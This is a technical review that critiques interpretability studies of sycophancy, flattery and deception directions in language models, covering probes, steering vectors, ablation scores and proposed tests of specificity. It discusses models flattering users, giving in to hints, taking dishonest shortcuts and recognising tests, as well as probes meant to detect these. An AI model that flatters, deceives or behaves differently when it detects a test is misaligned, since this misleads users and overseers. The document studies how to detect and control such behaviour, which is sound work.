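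Jain and colleagues rely heavily on the 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 (58 of 60 scenarios) to conclude that the modal structure "is not an artifact of persona conditioning". The fresh probes show that the modes' scenarios are separable without a persona prompt, but the scenarios for each mode also share a subject. A model that always answered honestly would still have to represent the difference between a tearful friend, a possible promotion and a furious boss, and a probe could separate the classes on that basis. Each scenario is labelled with the mode it was meant to induce, regardless of how the model replied. A classifier trained on the words of the scenarios would show how well the modes can be predicted from content alone.

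Transfer is better evidence because the two sets of prompts differ so much in form. At layer 22 the standardised probe classified 49 of 60 scenarios correctly, where guessing would get about 20, give or take 4. So something in the activations that distinguishes the personas also distinguishes the kinds of pressure.

That something could be the model's disposition to give in for a particular reason, as Jain and colleagues interpret it. It could also be subject matter, since the persona prompts mention the same things as the scenarios. The flattery prompt lists "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity" as reasons to agree, and the flattery scenarios offer recognition, promotion and belonging. The conflict-avoidant prompt mentions backlash and pushback, and its scenarios contain hostile people. The warm prompt describes what to do when others seem upset. A probe that distinguished upset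 people, rewards and hostility would transfer well even if the model never gave in to any of them.

The average directions for the modes agreed only weakly between the two sets, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.12. These are above the chance level of about 0.02, so the agreement is probably real, but even at 0.12, one direction accounts for only 1.4% of the other's squared length. Noise must have lowered the cosines somewhat, because each average in the new set covers only 20 scenarios. We can't tell by how much without knowing how well two halves of the new data agree.

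The last column of the table matters most for deviation vectors because it includes the neutral condition, the baseline that every deviation vector subtracts. With neutral as a fourth class, accuracy at layer 22 falls to 40 of 80. The probe would have scored 49 of 80 if it had kept its correct answers on the modes and missed every neutral scenario, so adding the neutral class also disrupted the classification of the modes. The distinction between a mode and neutral therefore transferred less well than the distinctions among the modes. One likely reason is that "neutral" means an honest person under social pressure in the original prompts, but a situation without pressure in the new ones.

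Standardisation also requires the whole set of scenarios, with equal numbers of each mode, which a monitor that reads one conversation at a time does not have.

A stronger version would put the same furious boss in every scenario, vary the stakes, and label each case by whether the model gives in. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) makes a similar comparison for deception by training probes on either instructed or spontaneous lies and testing each on the other kind.

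### Labels from claims and answers

Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled agreement using the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer, rather than persona prompts. They counted agreement as sycophantic if the claim was false and genuine if it was true. The reply "I think 18 − 12 = 5" can therefore be sycophantic or not, depending on what the user said, so no single word determines the label.

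They built nine datasets with just under 40,000 prompt–reply pairs in total before adding variations. One covers arithmetic, and the others cover cities and countries, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers, and general true and counterfactual claims. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts under a neutral prompt. The correct answer also had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one.

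To keep the praise direction from tracking only flattering words, the examples varied in sentence structure and adjectives, and included remarks that look like praise but aren't ("perfectly adequate", "You are not exceptional") and praise that contains a negative word ("terribly effective"). Activations were recorded at the end of the reply. In Qwen3 30B, praise was separable by layer 8. The directions for the two kinds of agreement had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 in the early layers and reached above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30.

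Using several datasets also reduces the influence of subject matter. In Llama 3.3 70B, a direction from arithmetic and one from general claims had a cosine of 0.68. This is far above the 0.08 to 0.12 that Jain and colleagues found between the directions from their two ways of inducing a mode, though they studied a different model and behaviour. The cosine depended heavily on the recording position, and was −0.12 two tokens before the end of the reply.

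The table shows how much steering with each direction changes the corresponding behaviour, in percentage points averaged across layers. The change in the most affected other behaviour is in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

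The effects were smaller on harder questions. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement direction lowered this to 45.3% and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 percentage points.

These results show that the model distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement. They don't show that it has a dedicated representation of either, because two simpler features would produce the same pattern. Let the first number below be 1 if the reply repeats the user's claim and −1 if it doesn't, and the second be 1 if the answer is false and −1 if it is true:

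- sycophantic agreement: (1, 1)
- genuine agreement: (1, −1)
- correct disagreement: (−1, −1)
- incorrect disagreement: (−1, 1)

If the four kinds are equally common, sycophantic agreement minus the average of the other three is (4/3, 4/3). The same subtraction for genuine agreement gives (4/3, −4/3), at right angles to the first. In early layers that represent agreement but not yet falsehood, both directions would be (4/3, 0), with a cosine of 1. The measured cosine fell from about 0.99 to 0.07, as this account would predict. Adding each kind's two numbers also gives sycophantic agreement the highest score of the four, which explains the high AUCs.

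The account also explains why the steering is selective. Pushes towards agreement and towards falsehood both make the model more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues are right that sycophantic and genuine agreement have different directions, but the model may build both from general features for agreeing and for being wrong.

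Their main datasets also contain replies the researchers constructed, so the directions describe how the model reads a sycophantic reply. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes its labels from what the model does. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model picks the same letter in all ten neutral attempts, then adds a hint towards another answer. A switch to the hinted answer counts as deceptive. The researchers also removed cases where the reply mentioned an answer key, since that would reveal the label. If the comparison runs contain the same kind of hint but the model keeps its answer, the hint can't reveal the label either.

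A common compromise is to keep the persona prompts, use several for each behaviour, and discard replies that don't show the behaviour. Filtering removes runs like Kumar's correct answers under an instruction to lie, but every remaining flattering reply still comes from a prompt that sets up a flattering persona. The discarded runs would be more useful as a comparison group. Researchers could take the activations from runs in which the persona flattered and subtract those from runs in which it spoke frankly, so that both sides had the same prompt. The persona may speak frankly in different kinds of situations, so these would still need to be balanced between the two groups.

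### Controls and what they exclude

No single control rules out every trace of the prompt.

| Control | Excludes | Does not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Several paraphrases per mode, tested on unseen ones | accidents of one wording | anything the paraphrases share |
| Prompts of equal length and detail | length and amount of description | vocabulary and subject matter |
| Prompts that mention the trait without inducing it | a direction for the topic | the effect of being told to act |
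| Inputs where both conditions call for the same answer | the content of the answer | the instruction |
| Deleting the instruction before reading the reply | information taken directly from the instruction | the wording of the reply |
| Removing known nuisance directions | linear effects of those nuisances | nuisances nobody thought of |
| Shuffled labels for probes | overfitting | any real difference between the prompts |

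Matched prompts can still differ in topic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, one framed as a test and one as ordinary use. The matching makes the direction unlikely to reflect unrelated features, but only one prompt in each pair refers to a test, so the direction could represent the topic of testing rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested. A request to help a child revise for a test would distinguish these explanations, because it mentions a test but is ordinary use.

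*Position* (2026) applies this idea to existing deception probes. It tests them on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, role-play as a medieval peasant whose errors reflect the limits of the character's knowledge, and requests to translate or recite a deceptive line. None of these is an attempt to deceive, but the probes often had high false-alarm rates. For flattery, a researcher could ask the neutral persona to translate a fawning letter and measure how far the activation moves along the flattery direction.

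Researchers can also stop a direction from carrying the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, compared two instructions telling a model to check different facts in the same list. They averaged the difference only over lists where both instructions had the same correct answer. The equivalent for flattery would be to use scenes where a colleague's work is excellent, so that the flatterer and the honest persona would both praise it.

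In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, each from two opposed system prompts. To validate the probes, they told a model to reply in, for example, the happiest way possible, deleted that instruction from the conversation, and ran the probe over the reply. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly in 31. The probes therefore respond to more than the instruction, although they may be responding to happy words in the happy replies.

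The probes passed this test but still weren't specific. When the next user message asked the model to rate its own state, the probes' scores at the start of the answer differed from those after an ordinary message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores by the same amount.

### Removing nuisance directions

A researcher can remove the effect of a known nuisance, such as prompt length, from a deviation vector by projecting it out, as with the components of neutral text. They could run the model on a long and a short version of the neutral persona, average the difference in activations, and scale the result to a unit vector *u*. The cleaned deviation vector is then δ − (δ · u) u.

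Suppose the first entry of an activation represents flattery and the second represents prompt length, and the deviation vector is (2, 6). If *u* is (0, 1), removing the component along *u* leaves (2, 0), as intended. But if the longer neutral persona is also a little more flattering, *u* might be (0.6, 0.8). Then δ · u is 6 and the cleaned vector is (−1.6, 1.2). The flattery entry now has the wrong sign, and some of the length effect remains. The nuisance prompts therefore need the same scrutiny as the prompts for the behaviour.

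Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether their three behaviours, praise and two kinds of agreement, were distinct. For each behaviour, they collected the directions from all nine datasets, removed the subspace these directions span from the activations, and scored what was left with the original directions. Removing the praise subspace left both kinds of agreement detectable, and removing either agreement subspace left praise detectable. In early layers, removing the subspace for one kind of agreement made the other harder to detect.

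Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its AUC to between 0.44 and 0.55, and the researchers count this as further support. But the direction used for scoring lies inside the subspace they removed. If they kept all nine directions in that subspace, removing it would make every score zero apart from rounding error, whatever the model represents. A new probe trained on the remaining activations would be a real test, because it could find traces of the behaviour in other directions.

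### A control task for the probes

Both sycophancy studies used shuffled labels as a control. But a probe can always find some difference between the activations from two different prompts, so performing better than the shuffled-label control doesn't show that the difference is behavioural.

A more demanding control would be to train a probe to tell apart two paraphrases of the same persona. If the probe could distinguish two descriptions of the same flatterer in unseen situations with 100% accuracy, then 100% accuracy at distinguishing flattery from warm accommodation would not be evidence that they are separate modes. For the sycophancy study, this control would require one new paraphrase of each of the four personas and 3,792 more prompts, but no generated replies. The same runs could also test whether a probe trained on the original wordings correctly classifies the modes under the new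 ones.

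## Testing a direction by adding and removing it

Even a probe that recognised flattery under every new wording would show only that the activations contain information about flattery. To find out whether the rest of the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. They can add the direction to a neutral run to test whether it is sufficient to make the model flatter, or remove it from a flattering run to test whether it is necessary.

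### Injection and ablation step by step

For both tests, Jain and colleagues choose a layer and take the first *k* principal components of a mode's deviation vectors. Write P for the table whose rows are these components, so that PᵀP*v* is the part of a vector *v* that lies along them, and *d* for the mode's mean deviation. The sufficiency test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a situation under the neutral persona.
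2. Add PᵀP*d* to the residual stream at the chosen layer.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the real mode run, as a fraction of the whole distance.

The necessity test has four:

1. Run the model on the situation under the mode's persona.
2. Replace the last token's activation *a* with *a* − PᵀP*a*, which has nothing left along the *k* directions.
3. Record the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without this change.
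4. Repeat with *k* random perpendicular directions, then with the layer's whole output set to zero.

The necessity score is

(KL for the mode's directions − KL for random directions) / (KL for the full layer − KL for random directions)

A score of 0 means that removing the mode's directions causes no more divergence than removing random ones, and a score of 1 means that it causes as much as wiping out the layer. If the divergence is 0.11 for the mode's directions, 0.01 for random ones and 2.01 for wiping out the layer, the score is 0.10/2.00, or 0.05.

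A direction can pass the adding test but fail the removal test. This happens when the persona can affect the output by two routes and either is enough. Adding the direction to one route produces the whole behaviour, but removing it from one route changes nothing because the other route still produces it.

### Recovering the modes from neutral runs

The table gives the fraction of each mode's shift that the injection recovered at layer 18. The ± figures are standard deviations, presumably across situations.

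| Directions | Warm accommodation | Flattery | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 ± 2.38 | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 0.57 ± 2.53 |
| 4 | 1.21 ± 3.31 | 0.92 ± 0.34 | 1.53 ± 5.55 |
| 8 | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.40 ± 2.32 |
| 16 | 0.89 ± 1.45 | 0.77 ± 0.26 | 0.12 ± 3.32 |
| 32 | 0.77 ± 1.38 | 0.77 ± 0.24 | 0.55 ± 2.01 |

The mean recovery is still informative when the spread is larger than the mean. If all 948 situations contributed, the standard error for warm accommodation with eight directions is 2.30/√948, or about 0.07, so the mean is almost certainly above zero. But a spread that large rules out claims about a typical situation. If the fractions were normally distributed, the injection would move the output the wrong way in about 35% of situations for warm accommodation and 43% for conflict avoidance, but almost never for flattery.

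The fractions of the persona's shift that the injection reproduces probably aren't normally distributed, because each is calculated by dividing by the persona's shift in that situation, which may be close to zero. Suppose the persona shifts the output by 10, 10 and 0.1 in three situations, and the injection shifts it by 8, 8 and 0.5. The fractions are 0.8, 0.8 and 5, which average 2.2, although the injection reproduced only 82% of the total shift. Jain and colleagues call the results for conflict avoidance unreliable and blame its small deviations. Dividing the injection's total shift by the persona's total shift would solve this, as would reporting medians.

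They treat eight directions as the most stable point for comparing the modes, but the spreads for all three modes are smallest at 32. With 32 directions, flattery and warm accommodation both score 0.77, so the claim that the model encodes flattery more compactly depends on the choice of eight. Oddly, flattery's score falls from 0.98 to 0.77 as the injection includes more of its mean deviation, so some of the added components must push the output the other way.

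Unlike the necessity test, the sufficiency test doesn't subtract the effect of random directions. The researchers also didn't inject one mode's directions and measure another mode's behaviour. The three mean deviations have cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 with one another, so injecting the one for warm accommodation might also recover much of the flattery. The 0.98 is therefore decent evidence that these eight directions can produce the same shift as the flattering persona, but not that they are specific to flattery.

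### Why removal had so little effect

Removing 32 principal components at layer 18 gave necessity scores below 0.003 for every mode. The highest scores at any layer were 0.063 for warm accommodation (layer 22), 0.044 for conflict avoidance (layer 26) and 0.011 for flattery (layer 26). Jain and colleagues require a score of 0.9 to call a set of directions a causal bottleneck. They conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly, so it does not depend on any one copy.

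The scores may be low mainly because their denominator is the effect of zeroing a layer's output. Zeroing destroys far more than the persona, so even a perfect removal of the persona would score well below 1. Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of that score. Removing ten attention heads together changed the warm mode's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.070, which they report as 4.4% of the full-layer effect, so the full-layer effect is about 1.6. The warm and neutral predictions differed by only 0.11 under the logit lens at layer 40, close to the output. An ablation that turned the warm prediction into the neutral one would therefore score about 0.11/1.6, or 0.07.

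| Mode | Full-layer effect (estimate) | Divergence from neutral at layer 40 | Score for a perfect removal (estimate) | Measured score at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm accommodation | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| Flattery | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Conflict avoidance | 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

These estimates assume that the full-layer effect is about the same in both experiments and that removal moves the prediction towards the neutral one, although KL divergence counts a change in any direction. Conflict avoidance's score of 0.044 at layer 26 exceeds its estimated maximum, so at least one assumption fails there. Still, a score of 0.063 could mean that removal eliminated most of the warm persona's effect on the next token, rather than 6% of it.

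If removal really did have little effect, redundancy within the activation is unlikely to be the reason. If the model stores flattery in two entries that rise together, the deviation vector might be (5, 5), and projecting out its direction removes both copies at once. The study's probes support this. After the top ten deviation directions were removed at layer 22, a probe correctly classified only 37% of the three modes' activations on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

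More plausibly, copies of the persona information remain elsewhere, since the ablation changed only the last token and later layers can still read the persona's description from earlier tokens. This is presumably why Xu's replies kept their typical persona words when the persona's effect was missing from the last prompt token. But if later layers repaired the damage, ablating at a later layer should have a larger effect, because fewer layers remain to repair it. The necessity scores instead fall after layer 26, to between 0.003 and 0.008 at layer 34.

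The evidence from attention heads is weaker than it appears. Jain and colleagues call a pair of heads redundant when removing both changes the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. Heads that compensate for each other would show the opposite pattern, because removing both would have a much larger effect than the small effects of removing each alone would add up to. Removing heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together changed the warm mode's predictions by 0.004, less than the 0.011 from removing head 11 alone. This suggests the two heads push the prediction in opposite directions.

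Some of the directions may instead be wrong. PCA picks the directions in which the deviation vectors vary most, and later layers may hardly use those. Flattery shows some sign of this. When the researchers replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components instead of those with the most variance, flattery's score at layer 22 rose from 0.008 to 0.068, while the other two modes' scores barely changed. But injecting the flattery direction recovered 98% of flattery's shift. That could not have happened if later layers ignored the direction, unless the injection worked by disturbing the model in some unrelated way.

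So copies at other tokens probably account for part of the low necessity, and for flattery PCA also seems to have missed directions that matter. A better ablation would separate these explanations. Instead of setting the component to zero, it would restore the value from the matched baseline:

*a* − PᵀP(*a* − *a*(baseline))

It would do this at every token after the persona's description, and its score would be the share of the gap to the neutral prediction that it closes:

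1 − KL(ablated run, neutral run) / KL(mode run, neutral run)

If the score is near 1 when the ablation covers all these tokens and near 0 when it covers only the last, the missing effect came from copies at other tokens. If the score is near 0 in both cases, the directions are probably wrong.

### Directions that detect but don't control

Other researchers have found directions that detect a distinction very well but have little or no useful effect when added. Galeone and colleagues compared 50 questions about invented places and things with 50 about real ones, and could easily detect the difference almost anywhere they looked in the model. One attention head in layer 9 separated the two sets perfectly, one neuron separated them with 88% accuracy, and the length of the name's embedding, before the model had computed anything, separated them with 83% accuracy.

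The difference-in-means direction made the model invent more answers. A second direction, the detecting direction, was built from the output weights by subtracting the weights for confident opening words from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding it lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Amplifying a feature that responded to unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, didn't increase refusals, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best separated the two kinds of question.

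This second detecting direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a refusal direction also taken from the output weights. Rotating it 15 degrees towards refusal raised that cosine to about 0.37. On 115 harder test questions, the rotated direction made the model refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of the 55 real questions. Code fences were far easier to control. A single direction could remove them, and none of 100 random directions affected them.

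Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a distinction from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett averaged the difference in activations between settled and open outcomes over 756 matched pairs of prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts written by another model.

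They then added the direction at several strengths while the model answered 648 prompts, each requiring a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change from the unsteered answers. Positive strengths push towards "settled".

| Strength | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
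| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Pushing the activations either way along the direction raised the average wager, as one would expect from a general disturbance. Within matched pairs, a larger difference along the direction didn't predict a larger difference in the wager (correlation 0.07) or the risk level (0.00).

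The intervention may have been too weak. To check this, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it classified each outcome as settled or open. The share it called settled rose only from 14% to 20% at a strength of +100, and fell to 12% at −100. They caution that some of these prompts contained the instructions twice. If steering barely changes the model's answer to a direct question about the distinction, its failure to change the wagers doesn't show that they are independent of the distinction.

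In both studies, the directions that failed were contrasts between kinds of question, such as questions about real and invented places, rather than kinds of answer. A model can represent a name as unfamiliar without that determining its reply. Deviation vectors contrast instructions, so they could fail for the same reason.

Usman's study of calm and pressuring feedback included a steering test with four prompts. In each, the model chose between A and B, where B was the dishonest shortcut. Usman added the pressure direction at a strength of 4, or subtracted it to push towards calm. The table gives the probability of choosing B.

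| Model | Unsteered | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |

The larger model moved as expected, and the smaller one moved in the opposite direction. Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent circuits for honesty, but concedes that four prompts are too few to tell. The opposite signs could simply come from an accidental preference for one letter. Usman added the vector at the last layer, where only the final output step remains, so it raises or lowers the score of the letter B relative to A by nearly the same amount in every prompt, whatever the options say. Swapping the options in half the prompts would test for such a preference.

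Features from sparse autoencoders can also be good at both detection and control. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers label these directions by the text that activates them. Such features had steered poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that features selected and labelled with a supervised procedure came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure that interpret the features, the selected features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Whether a direction is good at both detection and control thus depends partly on how researchers choose it.

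### A sycophancy direction that suppressed true claims

A direction can also control behaviour well but affect more than its label suggests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of 25 topics. The model played a friend in a casual conversation and answered yes or no to a claim from the user, such as "cats are better than dogs", and to the reverse claim in separate runs. Agreeing with both claims suggests sycophancy, while agreeing with only one suggests a stable opinion. For example, the model endorsed "books are better than movies" 90% of the time and mostly rejected the reverse.

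On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Buchan computed a direction at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, then added it at twice its natural length. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 88.9%, from a starting level of 93.2%. Agreement with true claims, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14.3% among claims with a similar starting level and by 20% across all the clear-cut facts. The result would have counted as a success in a standard evaluation, which would have measured only the sycophantic topics.

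The side effect depended on the prompt. At half the strength, agreement with true claims fell by only 3% in the casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, it fell from 100% to 70%. However, the model had almost no sycophancy to remove with that prompt, since it endorsed the claims on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time.

Buchan concludes that the direction represents disagreement in general, but that sycophantic agreement is much more susceptible to it than factual agreement. The gap between the two was 74.6%, compared with 7.3% for a random direction. The activations for the two kinds of agreement also varied along different directions. Their subspaces overlapped about half as much as those of random splits of the same data (0.153 against 0.317, where 1 means identical). But the steering direction projected almost equally onto both subspaces, so this geometry doesn't explain the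 gap.

The gap may simply reflect a uniform push away from "yes", because agreement rates near 100% can hide large differences in how strongly the model prefers that answer. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 everywhere. An opinion with 93% agreement has log-odds of about 2.6 and drops to 8%. A fact with 99.8% agreement has log-odds of about 6 and drops only to 73%. Before steering, the two would look much alike in 20 trials. The actual rates after steering were similar to these, at 9% for sycophantic topics and 72% for the clear-cut facts.

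The effect of Buchan's direction on true claims isn't surprising, because the direction contrasts agreeing with disagreeing without distinguishing deserved agreement from undeserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues included that distinction in their labels, and their direction for sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement nearly unchanged. The deviation vector for flattery also contrasts a flatterer with an honest person without regard to whether the praise is deserved, so subtracting it might stop the model from praising excellent work.

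### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering is successful and selective, it doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a short proof. For a small intervention, the change in the model's output scores is approximately linear:

output(*a* + α*v*) ≈ output(*a*) + αJ*v*

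Here α is the steering strength and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. If J*n* = 0 for some vector *n*, then

J(*v* + *n*) = J*v* + J*n* = J*v*

and *v* + *n* steers exactly like *v*. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two entries. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.37.

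This proof holds only within the local linear approximation, whose error grows with the square of α. It also treats J as fixed, but in a real transformer J changes with the prompt. A vector that has no effect on the doctor's office prompt may have one on the manager's meeting prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if *n* has no effect on any of them.

The experiments that accompany the proof don't establish that such directions are common. The researchers estimated the inert part of the space from activations on 200 prompts, and those activations can span at most 200 of Llama 3.1's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of J. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the estimated space matches the one in the proof.

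They also added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector, for traits such as formality and politeness. On average, this changed classifiers' ratings of the text little, but it did change the models' output scores. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the output scores by 118, compared with 113 for the steering vector itself.

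The researchers emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even more than adding a vector did. This is expected, because replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles to it is a change √2 times as long as adding one. If the added vectors were as disruptive as any others, the effect of adding one would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, times the effect of replacement. In Qwen this ratio ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. In Llama it was lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so the added vectors there may be somewhat less disruptive than random ones.

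Many vectors can raise a trait score equally but differ in other respects, because the score reduces the whole output to one number. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt are an example. More than one direction can also work for detection. Galeone and colleagues' two directions for invented names both separated the questions almost perfectly, although their cosine with each other was only 0.11.

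Successfully steering a model by adding a deviation vector therefore doesn't validate the angles between that vector and others. One part of the flattery vector might produce all the steering, while another part, which comes from the length of the prompt, has no effect on the output. That second part would still change the flattery vector's cosine with every other mode's vector.

### What predicts reliable steering

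Braun found that a vector steers more reliably when the individual pairs used to build it agree, using 250 pairs of answers for each behaviour and 500 other prompts for testing. Agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting vector. When it was higher, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer prompts. Even unrelated differences would give an average cosine slightly above zero, because each difference is part of the vector it is compared with. For 250 unrelated differences of equal length, it would be about 1/√250, or 0.06.

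A second predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. After projecting the activations onto the line between the two averages, Braun calculated

*d′* = (difference between the averages) / √(average of the two variances)

If the two groups' averages are 4 apart, *d′* is 4 when each group's standard deviation is 1, and 1 when each group's is 4. Behaviours with a higher *d′* were easier to steer. Sample size was rarely the problem, since for most behaviours the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500.

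These predictors may be less useful for persona prompts. Braun's pairs contrast answers that show the behaviour with answers that don't. In the sycophancy study, every flattering run uses the same persona description, and its wording could make the deviation vectors agree with one another even if its effects had nothing to do with flattery. In the study of invented names, the two kinds of question were perfectly separable, but steering with the difference between them backfired.

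A direction's length is also a poor guide to behaviour. In Usman's main experiment, pressure had the shortest of the seven directions but produced the most replies with shortcut language, 11 out of 20, while urgency had the longest and produced three.

Buchan found a way to predict the size of the steering effect on each topic without using activations. He measured how often the model agreed with each of the two opposing claims and took the lower rate. This rate correlated with the size of the effect across the original 25 topics (0.88), and predictions from those topics correlated with the actual effects on 12 new ones (0.84). One exception was the ethics of zoos. The model usually agreed with both sides, but steering lowered its agreement by only 24% instead of the predicted 72%. Buchan also tried the method on a Mistral model, where steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96%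 to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

### Tests that would justify calling a direction behaviour-specific

No single test is enough, because each failure described above would pass at least one of them. For flattery, a convincing case would combine five results:

1. **Detection.** The direction separates flattering replies from frank ones under persona descriptions that played no part in computing it, including cases where the model didn't follow its instructions.
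2. **Injection.** Adding it to neutral runs increases flattery, more so at higher strengths, and subtracting it reduces flattery. Random vectors of the same length do neither.
3. **Removal.** Restoring the neutral value along the direction, at every token where later layers could read it, closes most of the gap between the flattering and neutral replies.
4. **Selectivity.** Subtracting it leaves deserved praise and agreement with true claims intact, and adding it increases flattery more than it increases other kinds of sycophancy.
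5. **Consistency.** The effects have the right sign in nearly all situations, and the researchers report how often they don't.

The second and third tests should measure whole replies as well as the next token, because the flattering and neutral replies to Sarah's doctor begin much the same way.

To claim that flattery and warm accommodation are separate modes, researchers would also need to inject each mode's direction and measure both behaviours. If the flattery direction raised flattery by 0.5 and warmth by 0.1, and the warm accommodation direction raised flattery by 0.1 and warmth by 0.5, the two directions would control different behaviours. If all four increases were about 0.4, both directions would mostly be acting through what the modes share, however well a probe could tell the modes apart.

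A direction that fails the third test, removal, but passes the others could still be specific to flattery if the model has several ways of producing it, though subtracting the direction would not reliably stop the flattery. A direction that fails on selectivity shouldn't be called a flattery direction, even if it steers strongly. Different vectors can have the same effect, so a direction that passes all five tests may not be the only one that does.
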